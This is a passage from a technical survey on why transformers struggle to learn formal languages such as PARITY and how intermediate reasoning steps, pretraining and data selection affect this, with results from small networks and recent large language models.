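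The effect of repeating examples is further evidence that training matters. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites Charton and Kempe's finding that, for the same amount of training, transformers can learn some algorithmic tasks faster and better from a small set of repeated examples than from a large set used once. Repetition makes no difference to guess-and-check, because a network that fits an example also fits its copies.

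### A trivial language that becomes hard to learn

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained transformers on SpamLang, a language in which every string repeats a single symbol. After the first symbol, the model only has to copy the previous one. With suitable weights, a transformer can do this almost perfectly for an alphabet of any size.

The transformer had 106 million weights, not counting embeddings, and its final vector had 576 entries. Godey and Artzi trained it on 41 million symbols in total, with alphabets of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small alphabets, it learned the language at most learning rates. As the alphabet grew, training became more sensitive to the learning rate, until none of the tested rates worked. With the largest alphabet, the model sometimes repeated a symbol for a few steps and then switched to others.

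Godey and Artzi blame the output layer, which turns the final vector into one score per symbol. The ideal correction to the scores can have as many independent directions as there are symbols, but a small gradient step can change the scores in at most 2 × 576 = 1,152 directions. In several large language models, between 95% and 99% of the gradient's size was lost passing back through this layer. That figure can mislead, because the lost part consists of changes that the earlier layers could not produce with the current output layer. The gradients that reach those layers are still correct.

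The experiment also changes the amount of data per symbol. Each symbol occurs about 40,000 times on average when there are 1,024 symbols, but about 310 times when there are 131,072, so the failures may be partly due to a lack of examples.

In a second experiment, Godey and Artzi kept the vocabulary and data fixed and restricted the output layer instead. A model with an unrestricted output layer of width 4,096 needed about a sixteenth as much web text to match the final loss of a model restricted to width 32. But this restriction also limits which probabilities the model can express. SpamLang shows that training can fail on a language that is easy to express, but the cause is less certain. An output layer too narrow for the vocabulary cannot explain failures on PARITY, which has only two symbols.

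### Comparing optimisers

One can also change only the optimiser and keep the architecture and data fixed. Mingard and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta, all of which adapt the step size for each weight. The probabilities of the learned functions differed slightly but measurably between optimisers, and a different learning rate could offset the effect of changing the batch size.

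*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses sharpness-aware minimisation in transformers. This method looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low nearby. It learns different directions in the data at more similar speeds than gradient descent, so it is less biased towards simple solutions. This suggests that the optimiser can affect how simple a transformer's solution is, but the paper does not study formal languages.

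None of these studies compares SGD, Adam and the newer optimiser Muon on a formal language. A fair comparison would have to tune the learning rate and starting weights for each optimiser. Otherwise it could repeat the problem Peleg and Hein identified, where a poor choice of starting weights hid most of SGD's advantage.

### The training objective as a third cause

A network can also miss the correct rule because a different rule has a lower loss, in which case a better optimiser would make the problem worse. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir showed this in 2024 with a network they built by hand to solve a simple formal language perfectly. The network was not at a minimum of the usual training loss, even with standard penalties on large weights.

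Gradient descent can move a language model away from the correct probabilities when it minimises loss on a finite sample. Suppose a generator adds another *a* with probability ½, but does so in 55 of the 100 cases in the training data. A model that uses ½ has an average loss of 0.693 on these cases, while a model that uses 0.55 has a lower loss of 0.688.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir replaced the usual loss with description length, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using it. With this objective, the correct network was at an optimum. In the example, using 0.55 instead of 1/2 saves only 0.7 bits when encoding the 100 cases. But writing 0.55 as 11/20 takes nine binary digits, while 1/2 takes three, so the correct probability gives the shorter total description.

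This objective is harder to optimise because the number of bits changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Replacing the loss may therefore also require a different search method, which makes it difficult to attribute an improvement to the objective alone. Peters and colleagues' experiment with noisy inputs separates the effect of the objective from that of the search method more clearly. They changed the loss to reward sensitivity but still trained by gradient descent, and this changed what the transformers learned.

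## Making a hard language learnable with intermediate steps

In most of the experiments so far, the transformer had to answer as soon as it had read the string. PARITY becomes much easier if the transformer first writes down the parity of each prefix, reading each result back before writing the next. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a scratchpad. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the steps for 10110 are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

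| Step | Bit read | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so the string has an odd number of ones and does not belong to PARITY.

Researchers usually train the network to predict each step from the correct earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing. At test time, the network has to use its own earlier steps instead. A wrong step makes every later result wrong until another error reverses it. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the final answer is right 96% of the time for 40 bits but only 68% of the time for 500.

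### What the steps add to expressivity

Chiang and Cholak's transformer recognises PARITY without written steps, so expressivity cannot be why steps help with PARITY. Expressivity does matter for languages such as the S5 word problem, which is probably outside TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that the languages a transformer can recognise depend on how the number of steps it writes grows with the input length n.

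| Number of steps | Languages |
|---|---|
| none | within TC0 |
| about log n | within L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| proportional to n | includes all regular languages, and stays within the context-sensitive ones |
| polynomial in n | exactly P |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n steps help. A linear number of steps is enough to simulate any finite automaton, because the transformer can write the automaton's state after every symbol. With more steps, it can simulate a Turing machine, a general model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the transformer computes the machine's position on its tape by adding up its past movements.

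These constructions need a way to match numbers computed at different positions. Averaging gives position i the fractions x/i and 1/i, where x is some count, so two positions with the same count have different fractions. Merrill and Sabharwal apply layer normalisation to the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), which removes the dependence on i by rescaling the vector to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if their counts are equal and lower otherwise.

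For counts of 3 and 4 the dot product is 0.997, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. The proof assumes average-hard attention, which selects the highest score however small the margin. Softmax attention would barely distinguish the two larger counts unless its scores were enormous. The construction therefore shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but gives little reason to expect training to find them.

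### Low sensitivity at every step

Each step of the running parity depends on only two symbols, the next bit and the previous result, so its sensitivity is 2 at any input length, whereas computing PARITY directly on n bits has sensitivity n. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer writes out the states of any finite automaton, the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit.

With intermediate steps, their theorem no longer implies that the solution must be sharp. This does not prove that a flat solution exists, but their experiment suggests that one does. When they trained a transformer to write the running parity, sharpness stayed low and increased little, even at lengths of about 300. Without the steps, it had approached 1 at about 30 bits.

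This explanation depends on the transformer reading its earlier results back. Butoi and colleagues' extra labels also gave the running parity, but they hardly helped on long strings. The transformers could not read back their earlier answers, so each answer still depended on the whole prefix.

### A gradient signal for each hidden bit

Written steps also help transformers learn the parity of a hidden set of bits, where no single bit correlates with the final label. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), each step gives the parity of the hidden bits read so far. If the string is 01010 and the hidden bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4, their values are 0, 1 and 1, so the steps are 0, 1 and 0.

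The next result equals the next hidden bit if the current result is 0, and the opposite of that bit if the current result is 1. Within each case, the next hidden bit correlates perfectly with the correct output, and no other input bit correlates with that output. Gradient descent can therefore identify one hidden bit per intermediate step instead of finding the whole set at once.

Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer learns this way from a number of strings proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors. The order of training resembles that for the occurrence language. The feed-forward network first learns the correlation, then attention concentrates on the right bit, and finally the feed-forward network learns to combine that bit with the current result.

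They proved that without the steps, the number of training strings must grow exponentially with k, the number of hidden bits, even though a one-layer transformer can express the function. They argue that a network trained on each string only a few times has to store what it learns in its weights, and a small network cannot store enough to identify the hidden bits. Unlike the statistical query bounds, this result covers SGD without added noise, but it applies only to networks below a certain size and to a fixed number of passes through the data.

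In experiments with strings of 100 bits, a transformer with one layer and one head could not learn parities of four or more hidden bits from 10 million fresh strings without intermediate steps. With the steps, it learned parities of 20 to 100 hidden bits, and the number of strings it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits. With 100 hidden bits, the task is PARITY restricted to strings of length 100.

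Repeating the data also helped, which the proof does not rule out. When the parity depended on six hidden bits out of 20, most transformers trained without intermediate steps learned it from 10,000 strings, given up to 1,000 passes over the data. With intermediate steps, five passes were enough. More data could hurt. A four-layer transformer trained without the steps succeeded with 50,000 repeated strings but failed with a million.

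### A tree of two-bit parities

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) combine the hidden bits in pairs instead of one after another. With eight hidden bits, four nodes compute the parities of pairs, two nodes combine those results, and a final node gives the answer. Each bit is +1 or −1, so the correct value of a node is the product of the two values below it (its children).

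Only attention is trainable, and it depends only on position. The model applies a fixed function φ to the average that attention computes, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If a node attends equally to its children a and b, the average (a + b)/2 is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so the output is the required product ab. Training only has to find the positions of each node's two children.

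At the start, each node attends equally to everything before it, so its average z is close to zero. There the function is approximately

φ(z) ≈ −1 + cz²

where c is a positive constant. Squaring the average produces the products of all pairs of earlier symbols. Only the product of the two children equals the node's correct value on every string, and the other products match it only by chance. The gradient therefore raises the attention scores of the two children most, and one sufficiently large step moves nearly all the attention to them.

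The training set has to be large enough to keep the chance matches small. Each position appears in about n products, one for each possible partner. With N training strings, an irrelevant product has a correlation of about 1/√N with the correct value, so n of them could add up to n/√N. Keeping this sum below the true signal of 1 takes more than n² strings, or more than 4,096 for 64 bits. The theorem requires n^(2+ε) strings for some ε above zero.

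All nodes can learn in the same step because teacher forcing supplies the correct values of their children and the loss includes an error for every node. Kim and Suzuki also proved a limit for training on the final answer alone, but the gap between the two kinds of training is modest when the training set is polynomial in size. With n¹² strings, their bound shows only that training on the final answer takes more than about n^(1/4) gradient steps, or three for 64 bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap becomes exponential only with exponentially many strings.

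### When the model has to use its own steps

Training is harder if the network has to build on its own results. At first, every node outputs a value close to −1 regardless of the string, so the nodes above it receive no useful information. The higher nodes' errors still produce gradients, which can disrupt learning in the lower nodes.

Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter. They add unlabeled random strings and check the network's outputs on them. If a level of the tree outputs −1 almost every time, the filter sets the outputs of the higher levels to zero. They also let each node attend only to lower levels, and round the weights to whole numbers after every update. The network then learns one level per gradient step, so 32 hidden bits take five steps.

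The method removes the correct steps from the network's input but still requires them as labels, because the loss compares every node with its correct value.

Kim and Suzuki tested the approach on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with 32 hidden bits. Training on the final answer alone made almost no progress. A network that used its own intermediate steps without the filter learned some of the nodes but then became unstable, and its final answers never improved. Networks trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the task.

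### Reusing a model that compares two symbols

PARITY can also be solved without training on it. Huang and colleagues use their one-layer transformer, which learned even pairs, to compare the first and last symbols of the string repeatedly. After each comparison, a program appends 0 if the two symbols match and 1 if they differ, then deletes the first symbol. For 10110 this takes four rounds.

| Round | String | First | Last | Symbol appended |
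|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 01101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The running parity starts with the last bit, and each comparison adds one more bit to it. A final 1 means the number of ones is odd. Because the string keeps its length, the transformer never has to process positions beyond those in its training data.

Huang and colleagues also trained a transformer to carry out the steps itself, without deleting anything. It has to compare the last symbol with the first input symbol, then with the second, and so on. When they trained on these comparisons alone, the gradient vanished, because the training set lacked the one-symbol strings that give even-pairs training its first signal. Adding shorter even-pairs strings to the training set prevented this.

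They proved that training then proceeds in the same two phases as for even pairs. Their experiment, however, used PARITY strings of only four symbols.

### Whether the steps work on longer inputs

The proofs for Wen and colleagues' chain, the tree and the repeated comparisons all use separate embeddings or attention scores for each position, so they do not cover strings longer than those in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by identifying each step by name. An input in its task is a chain of assignments such as b = +a and c = −b, together with the value of a. The transformer writes the value of b, then that of c, and so on. It finds the next assignment by looking for the one that uses the variable it has just evaluated.

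Training starts with chains of one assignment, which teach the feed-forward network to apply an action to a value. Chains of two then teach attention to choose the right assignment. How far the result generalises depends on the actions:

- Suppose exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with rotations of a ring. The transformer then handles chains of up to about d^c assignments, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.
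- If the actions are all the permutations of the states, it handles only chains up to a constant multiple of the training length.

Permutations are harder because different actions can have the same effect on the current state. With five states, 24 of the 120 permutations send state 1 to state 2. A wrong assignment therefore often leads to the right value, and attention concentrates less sharply on the correct assignment. Longer chains contain more of these misleading assignments.

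Self-training can overcome this limit. The model writes steps for chains twice as long as those it has learned, then trains on its own output. Huang and colleagues proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to a maximum of d. In their experiments on permutations of five states, several rounds raised performance to the level of the rotation task. Tracking such permutations is probably outside TC0, so written steps let gradient descent learn a task that the same transformer probably could not express without them.

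The theorem does not strictly cover PARITY. PARITY's two actions, keep and swap, satisfy the condition for good generalisation, but the proof requires the number of states to grow with the vocabulary. The proof also fixes most attention weights at zero and trains only those that compare variable names, so looking up assignments by name is partly built in. Longer chains also require a larger vocabulary, because every variable needs its own name.

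### The barrier for a fixed alphabet

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* applies the idealised learner behind the C-RASP guarantee to intermediate steps written with a vocabulary that cannot grow. It proves that if a C-RASP program can generate the steps for a language from a finite alphabet, the language is in TC0, even if the program can use position information. It concludes that for a language outside TC0, the learner fails on some longer inputs for infinitely many training lengths.

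Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions still exist, but they depend on operations that do not generalise well to longer strings, such as finding a symbol by its position or the latest value written to a memory cell. The second is the same problem as in the flip-flop language.

PARITY is in TC0, so the barrier does not rule out a suitable chain, but the chain's format matters. To write the running parity, the network has to look up the i-th input bit by position at step i. The paper instead uses a chain that alternates E and O, starting with E, until it has one more symbol than the input has ones. For 10110, which has three ones, the chain is E O E O, and the final O means odd. For this chain, the network only has to compare two counts and look at the last symbol it wrote.

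For harder problems, the proposed solution adds a unique "signpost" token to each input position, so that the network can look up a position by matching tokens. It also logs each change to a memory cell together with the old value, so that the network can work out the current value by counting changes instead of finding the latest one. For example, if a cell starts at 0 and the log contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, its current value must be 1.

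The paper proves that, given an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn steps that compute any computable function and remain correct on longer inputs. The number of steps is proportional to the input length plus the running time of the Turing machine that computes the function. This fits with the positive theorem of 2025, where variable names serve much the same purpose as signposts.

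In experiments with six-layer transformers trained on strings of length up to 30, the new format for PARITY worked well up to length 60, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On S5, signposts alone worked well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved performance further. These results come from the three best runs for each task and format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer strings, so they do not show how reliably training succeeds.

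### Choosing examples of the right difficulty

The even-pairs strings and the one-assignment chains create a signal that helps the network learn harder examples. But easy examples may not teach it a rule that generalizes far enough, and examples beyond its ability can teach it the wrong rule.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a task without written steps. The network has to decide which vertices of a graph are connected by a path. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers and non-negative weights can do this for every graph in which connected vertices are at most 3^L edges apart, and that no such transformer can do it for all graphs with longer distances. Each layer can triple the distance because it combines three shorter paths.

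A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 vertices was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, it almost never got the whole graph right, even though the longest distance was nine edges, which is the limit for two layers.

The transformer failed because its training data included graphs with connections too long for the path-finding method to detect. To reduce its loss on these graphs, the network learned a shortcut, predicting that two vertices are connected if both have many neighbours. The shortcut increases the loss on disconnected graphs, but it still lowers the total loss when too many connected pairs are beyond the method's limit. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with distances above nine, the same transformer generalised to the chains.

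Removing too many graphs from the training data also hurt performance. A one-layer model can handle distances of up to three, but when trained only on graphs with shorter distances, it failed to generalise to graphs with a distance of three. Including a small share of graphs with distances above three did little harm.

### Who supplies the steps

These remedies differ in what someone has to know before training starts.

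| Remedy | Needed for training | Extra work to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing automaton states | the correct state after every symbol | one written symbol per input symbol |
| Tree over k hidden bits | the hidden positions and every node's correct value | k − 1 results, in log₂ k rounds if the network computes each level together |
| Reusing an even-pairs model | labels for even pairs, and a person who knows the link to PARITY | n − 1 runs and a program that edits the string |
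| Self-training | correct steps for short chains | one written value per assignment |
| Signposts and recorded changes | steps in the special format, and a token for every position up to the longest input | a longer chain |
| Removing graphs that are too hard | the distances in each graph and an estimate of the network's limit | none |

For a known regular language, the steps are easy to produce, because a short program can run the automaton and print its states. For a hidden parity, whoever writes the steps must already know which bits matter. Success with these steps therefore shows that a transformer can learn a procedure from demonstrations, which is much easier than discovering the hidden bits from labelled strings.

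Writing out the steps also makes the transformer slower on new strings. Training with teacher forcing can still process all the steps in parallel, because the correct ones are already in the input. But to answer a new string of 1,000 bits, the transformer has to write about 1,000 results one after another, just as an LSTM has to update its state 1,000 times. The LSTM keeps only its current state between updates, while the transformer has to search a text that grows to twice the length of the input.

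## Deciding what the results say about large language models

Unlike the networks in most of these experiments, a large language model has learned from a huge range of text, usually without training on the formal language in question. It is also larger, and it can often write intermediate steps or run code before it answers. It may therefore overcome a limit found in a small network, or fail at a task that a small network learns easily.

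Small transformers learn MAJORITY almost perfectly when they train on it, for example. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quickly fell to chance on MAJORITY and two other problems when it had to answer without reasoning. With reasoning it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.)

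### What pretraining changes in copying and retrieval

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, removes the limits that C-RASP predicts. In some of their tasks, the model must find the neighbour of a given symbol. In the string x3y5x7, for example, 3 follows the first x and 7 follows the last. In other tasks, the model must copy the whole string, forwards or backwards.

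The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had 7 to 70 billion weights, with a few worked examples followed by strings of 10 to 50 symbols. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 model on strings of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

| Task | Extended C-RASP program | Pretrained models, up to 50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 symbols |
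|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | yes | good to the right, worse to the left | perfect |
| Neighbour of the first of several occurrences | yes | poor | perfect |
| Neighbour of the last of several occurrences | no | poor | not perfect |
| Copy without repeated symbols | yes | good forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
| Copy with repeated symbols | no | nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | not perfect |

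The limit on copying repeated symbols reappeared on longer inputs, after pretraining had seemed to remove it. The models made occasional errors when copying about 500 tokens of randomised placeholder text. Nearly all of these errors began where the theory predicts, after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the passage. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, perhaps because meaningful text gives more clues about what comes next.

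Pretraining also left models worse at copying backward than forward, which the theory does not predict because C-RASP treats left and right alike. Veitsman and colleagues found that induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it, are stronger in pretrained models than the heads that copy what came before it. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and disabling the other heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads the task needed, and the difference between the two directions largely disappeared.

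The fine-tuning results match the theory on every task, but they come from one fairly small and old model and include only runs whose training loss reached zero. They show that pretraining on text did not remove this model's length limits. Whether such limits matter for models trained on very long inputs is still open.

### How pretraining affects the learned algorithm

Pretraining can also influence which algorithm a model learns. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained and some randomly initialized, to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100.

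To identify the algorithm, the researchers ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They then copied the internal vectors for part of the sequence from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. They found two methods:

- Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the results, as in the construction that needs about log n layers.
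- Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. They then found the right order among the rest by a similar process of combination.

Li and colleagues found no sign that any model simulated the rearrangements one at a time across its layers.

Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the pairwise method, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to compute parity first. GPT-2 models split about evenly whether or not they were pretrained. The order of the training data could also change which method a model learned. The pairwise models were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but accuracy in both groups fell steeply not far beyond the training length. The experiment doesn't show whether language models use either method to follow events described in ordinary text.

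### Training on formal languages before text

Formal languages can also serve as training material. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models briefly on a formal language and then on web text. They expected the best results from languages that have both nested structure, as sentences do, and a C-RASP program.

They compared four languages using models with 160 million weights:

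| Language | Example | C-RASP program | Effect on the later loss on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kinds of bracket, each balanced on its own | ([)] | yes | largest improvement |
| 64 kinds of bracket, properly nested | ([]) | no | second-largest improvement |
| One kind of bracket | (()) | yes | smaller improvement |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | no | harmful |

The language that helped most fits the hypothesis, but the order of the next two does not. Properly nested brackets of many kinds have no C-RASP program, yet they helped more than brackets of a single kind. The number of symbols could explain this difference, since the first language has 128 and the second has two.

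Training first on random strings made the later loss worse, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. Artificial strings that matched the best language's frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples, but did not follow its rule, helped less than the language itself.

Training first on brackets let a larger model, with a billion weights, reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens. It needed 1.63 billion tokens when trained on text alone, but 1.10 billion in total when the first 30 million or so were brackets. Those brackets replaced about 560 million tokens of text. However, 1.63 billion tokens is fewer than two per weight, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would last through a much longer training run. In the smaller models, too much bracket training made the results worse.

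Some of what the models learned from brackets remained useful for text. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket language. After training on text, a model that kept only these heads predicted text better and judged grammar more accurately than one that kept a random half, though it did worse than the full model.

### Current models with and without written steps

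Three papers compare the same models with reasoning switched on and off: *Reasoning about Reasoning*, *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), and *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026).

| Task | Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY and two other problems | GPT-5.2 | falls to chance | nearly perfect | *Reasoning about Reasoning* |
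| Moving or deleting only unlocked files | Qwen3-8B | 22.8% of attempts hit a locked file | 1.4% to 2.3% | Mouseli and Moayedi |
| Following four objects through swaps | 13 models | baseline | 4.6 times the length (median) | Dai and Fan |
| Counting identical items | 77 models | baseline | no change (median) | Dai and Fan |

The file task contains a small version of PARITY. The model sees which files are locked at the start. Later messages indicate that a file's lock has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so the answer depends on whether the number of switches is odd or even. A standard episode has at most three such messages, yet Qwen3-8B often made mistakes when it acted without reasoning.

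The content of the reasoning mattered, because replacing it with the same number of dots did not bring the benefit. Old notes could also mislead the model when a later switch made them wrong. In 75 such cases where the file had just become locked, Qwen3-8B moved the file 31 times without new reasoning and 21 times with new reasoning.

Counting is the exception to the pattern. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical items and measured the longest string each model could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items and the best result was 627. Reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median case but did not raise the median limit. According to Dai and Fan, a model cannot match a subtotal written halfway through to a particular item when all the items look the same. The signpost tokens described earlier solve a similar problem by giving every position its own label. In the swapping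 task the objects have names, so the model can find its place again.

The counting limit also depends on how the string is written. One model could count up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

The newest results, from November 2026, are in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Its benchmark, StateBench, asks for the final values of several variables after 8 to 64,000 updates. There are four levels of difficulty, which correspond to classes of regular languages:

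- Each variable keeps its initial value (R-trivial).
- Updates replace a variable's value with a new one (star-free).
- Updates add a number to a variable, modulo a fixed number (solvable groups).
- Updates can also swap two variables (all regular languages).

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released in September 2026, did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance at some input length between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, usually at least several hundred updates. Current models can therefore follow the harder kinds of update over short inputs but not reliably over long ones. The paper does not report how much reasoning the models could use or whether they could run code.

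Running code should make a large difference, because a short program can carry out all the updates exactly or count any number of items. Dai and Fan disabled tools for their counting test, so the limits they found do not apply to a model that can write and run such a program.

A model that can run code must still write the correct program. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 to construct finite automata for regular languages. On unfamiliar problems, the models made errors that persisted under every prompting method, and hints mainly corrected the shallow ones. Newer models have replaced all three, so these failures may not describe current ability. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), OpenAI's o3 solved 33% of tasks on regular languages and 25% of tasks on context-sensitive ones.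 o3 is an older model, so these results may also be out of date.

### The dispute over relevance

Researchers who consider formal languages relevant argue that these languages isolate mechanisms that are hard to see in ordinary text. In a large body of text, tasks overlap and are hard to label. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues point out that a model may need few examples of a new programming language if that language resembles Python, which is already common in the data. It is then hard to tell how much the model learned from those examples and how much from Python.

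Practical tasks can also contain regular languages. Yang, Veseli and colleagues give the examples of matching braces to a fixed depth in structured data and of an AI agent that must track its environment through a series of actions.

The copying errors are the best evidence for this view. The theory predicted which positions would cause trouble, and large pretrained models failed at those positions in text they had not trained on. The file task adds an example of an error with a practical consequence.

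Two other findings are suggestive but weaker. The StateBench researchers measured how often changing a variable during a program could change its output. They found many highly sensitive programs in a set of Python exercises and concluded that code often requires the harder kinds of state tracking. But the theorem they rely on concerns how sensitivity grows with length, so high sensitivity in a short program does not show that it requires such tracking. Dai and Fan found that models that count further also tend to complete longer tasks, as measured by the research organisation METR, even after allowing for general ability. They found this correlation in data from 24 models, after searching through 66 benchmarks.

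The opposing argument is that results about worst-case strings, unlimited length and tiny models are weak evidence about systems that use tools and long reasoning. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge part of this argument in their introduction, noting that large models have many more layers and that pretraining may give them abilities that small networks never acquire. GPT-5.2's rise from chance to nearly perfect accuracy is strong evidence that a limit on immediate answers need not limit the whole system.

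Pretrained models also fail in ways that formal difficulty does not explain. They did poorly at finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, although a C-RASP program can do this. In StateBench, small pretrained models were almost perfect on R-trivial problems written as sentences about "magic numbers", but close to chance when the same problems were written about spreadsheet cells. A theory based only on the underlying language cannot predict that difference.

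The two positions partly concern different situations. Formal results are most informative when a model must answer immediately or follow a long series of changes without external help. They are less informative about short inputs, or about tasks that the model can hand to a program. Written reasoning falls in between, because it lets a model handle longer inputs on many tasks but doesn't guarantee success on even longer ones.

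### Which claims transfer

A finding carries over only if its conditions match both the large model and the way people use it.

- **Proofs of impossibility** apply to transformers of any size that meet their assumptions and answer at once. They do not apply once the model can write enough steps or run code, and they rarely give the length at which failure begins.
- **Failures in small networks** are a reason to test a large model on the same kind of problem, at increasing lengths and with reasoning both on and off. They do not predict its score.
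- **Successes in small networks** show what the architecture can learn when it trains on the task. A pretrained model may still fail without that training, as GPT-5.2 did on MAJORITY.
- **Exact figures**, such as the number of examples needed or the length at which accuracy drops, depend on the model, the data and the format. Researchers have to measure them again for each system.
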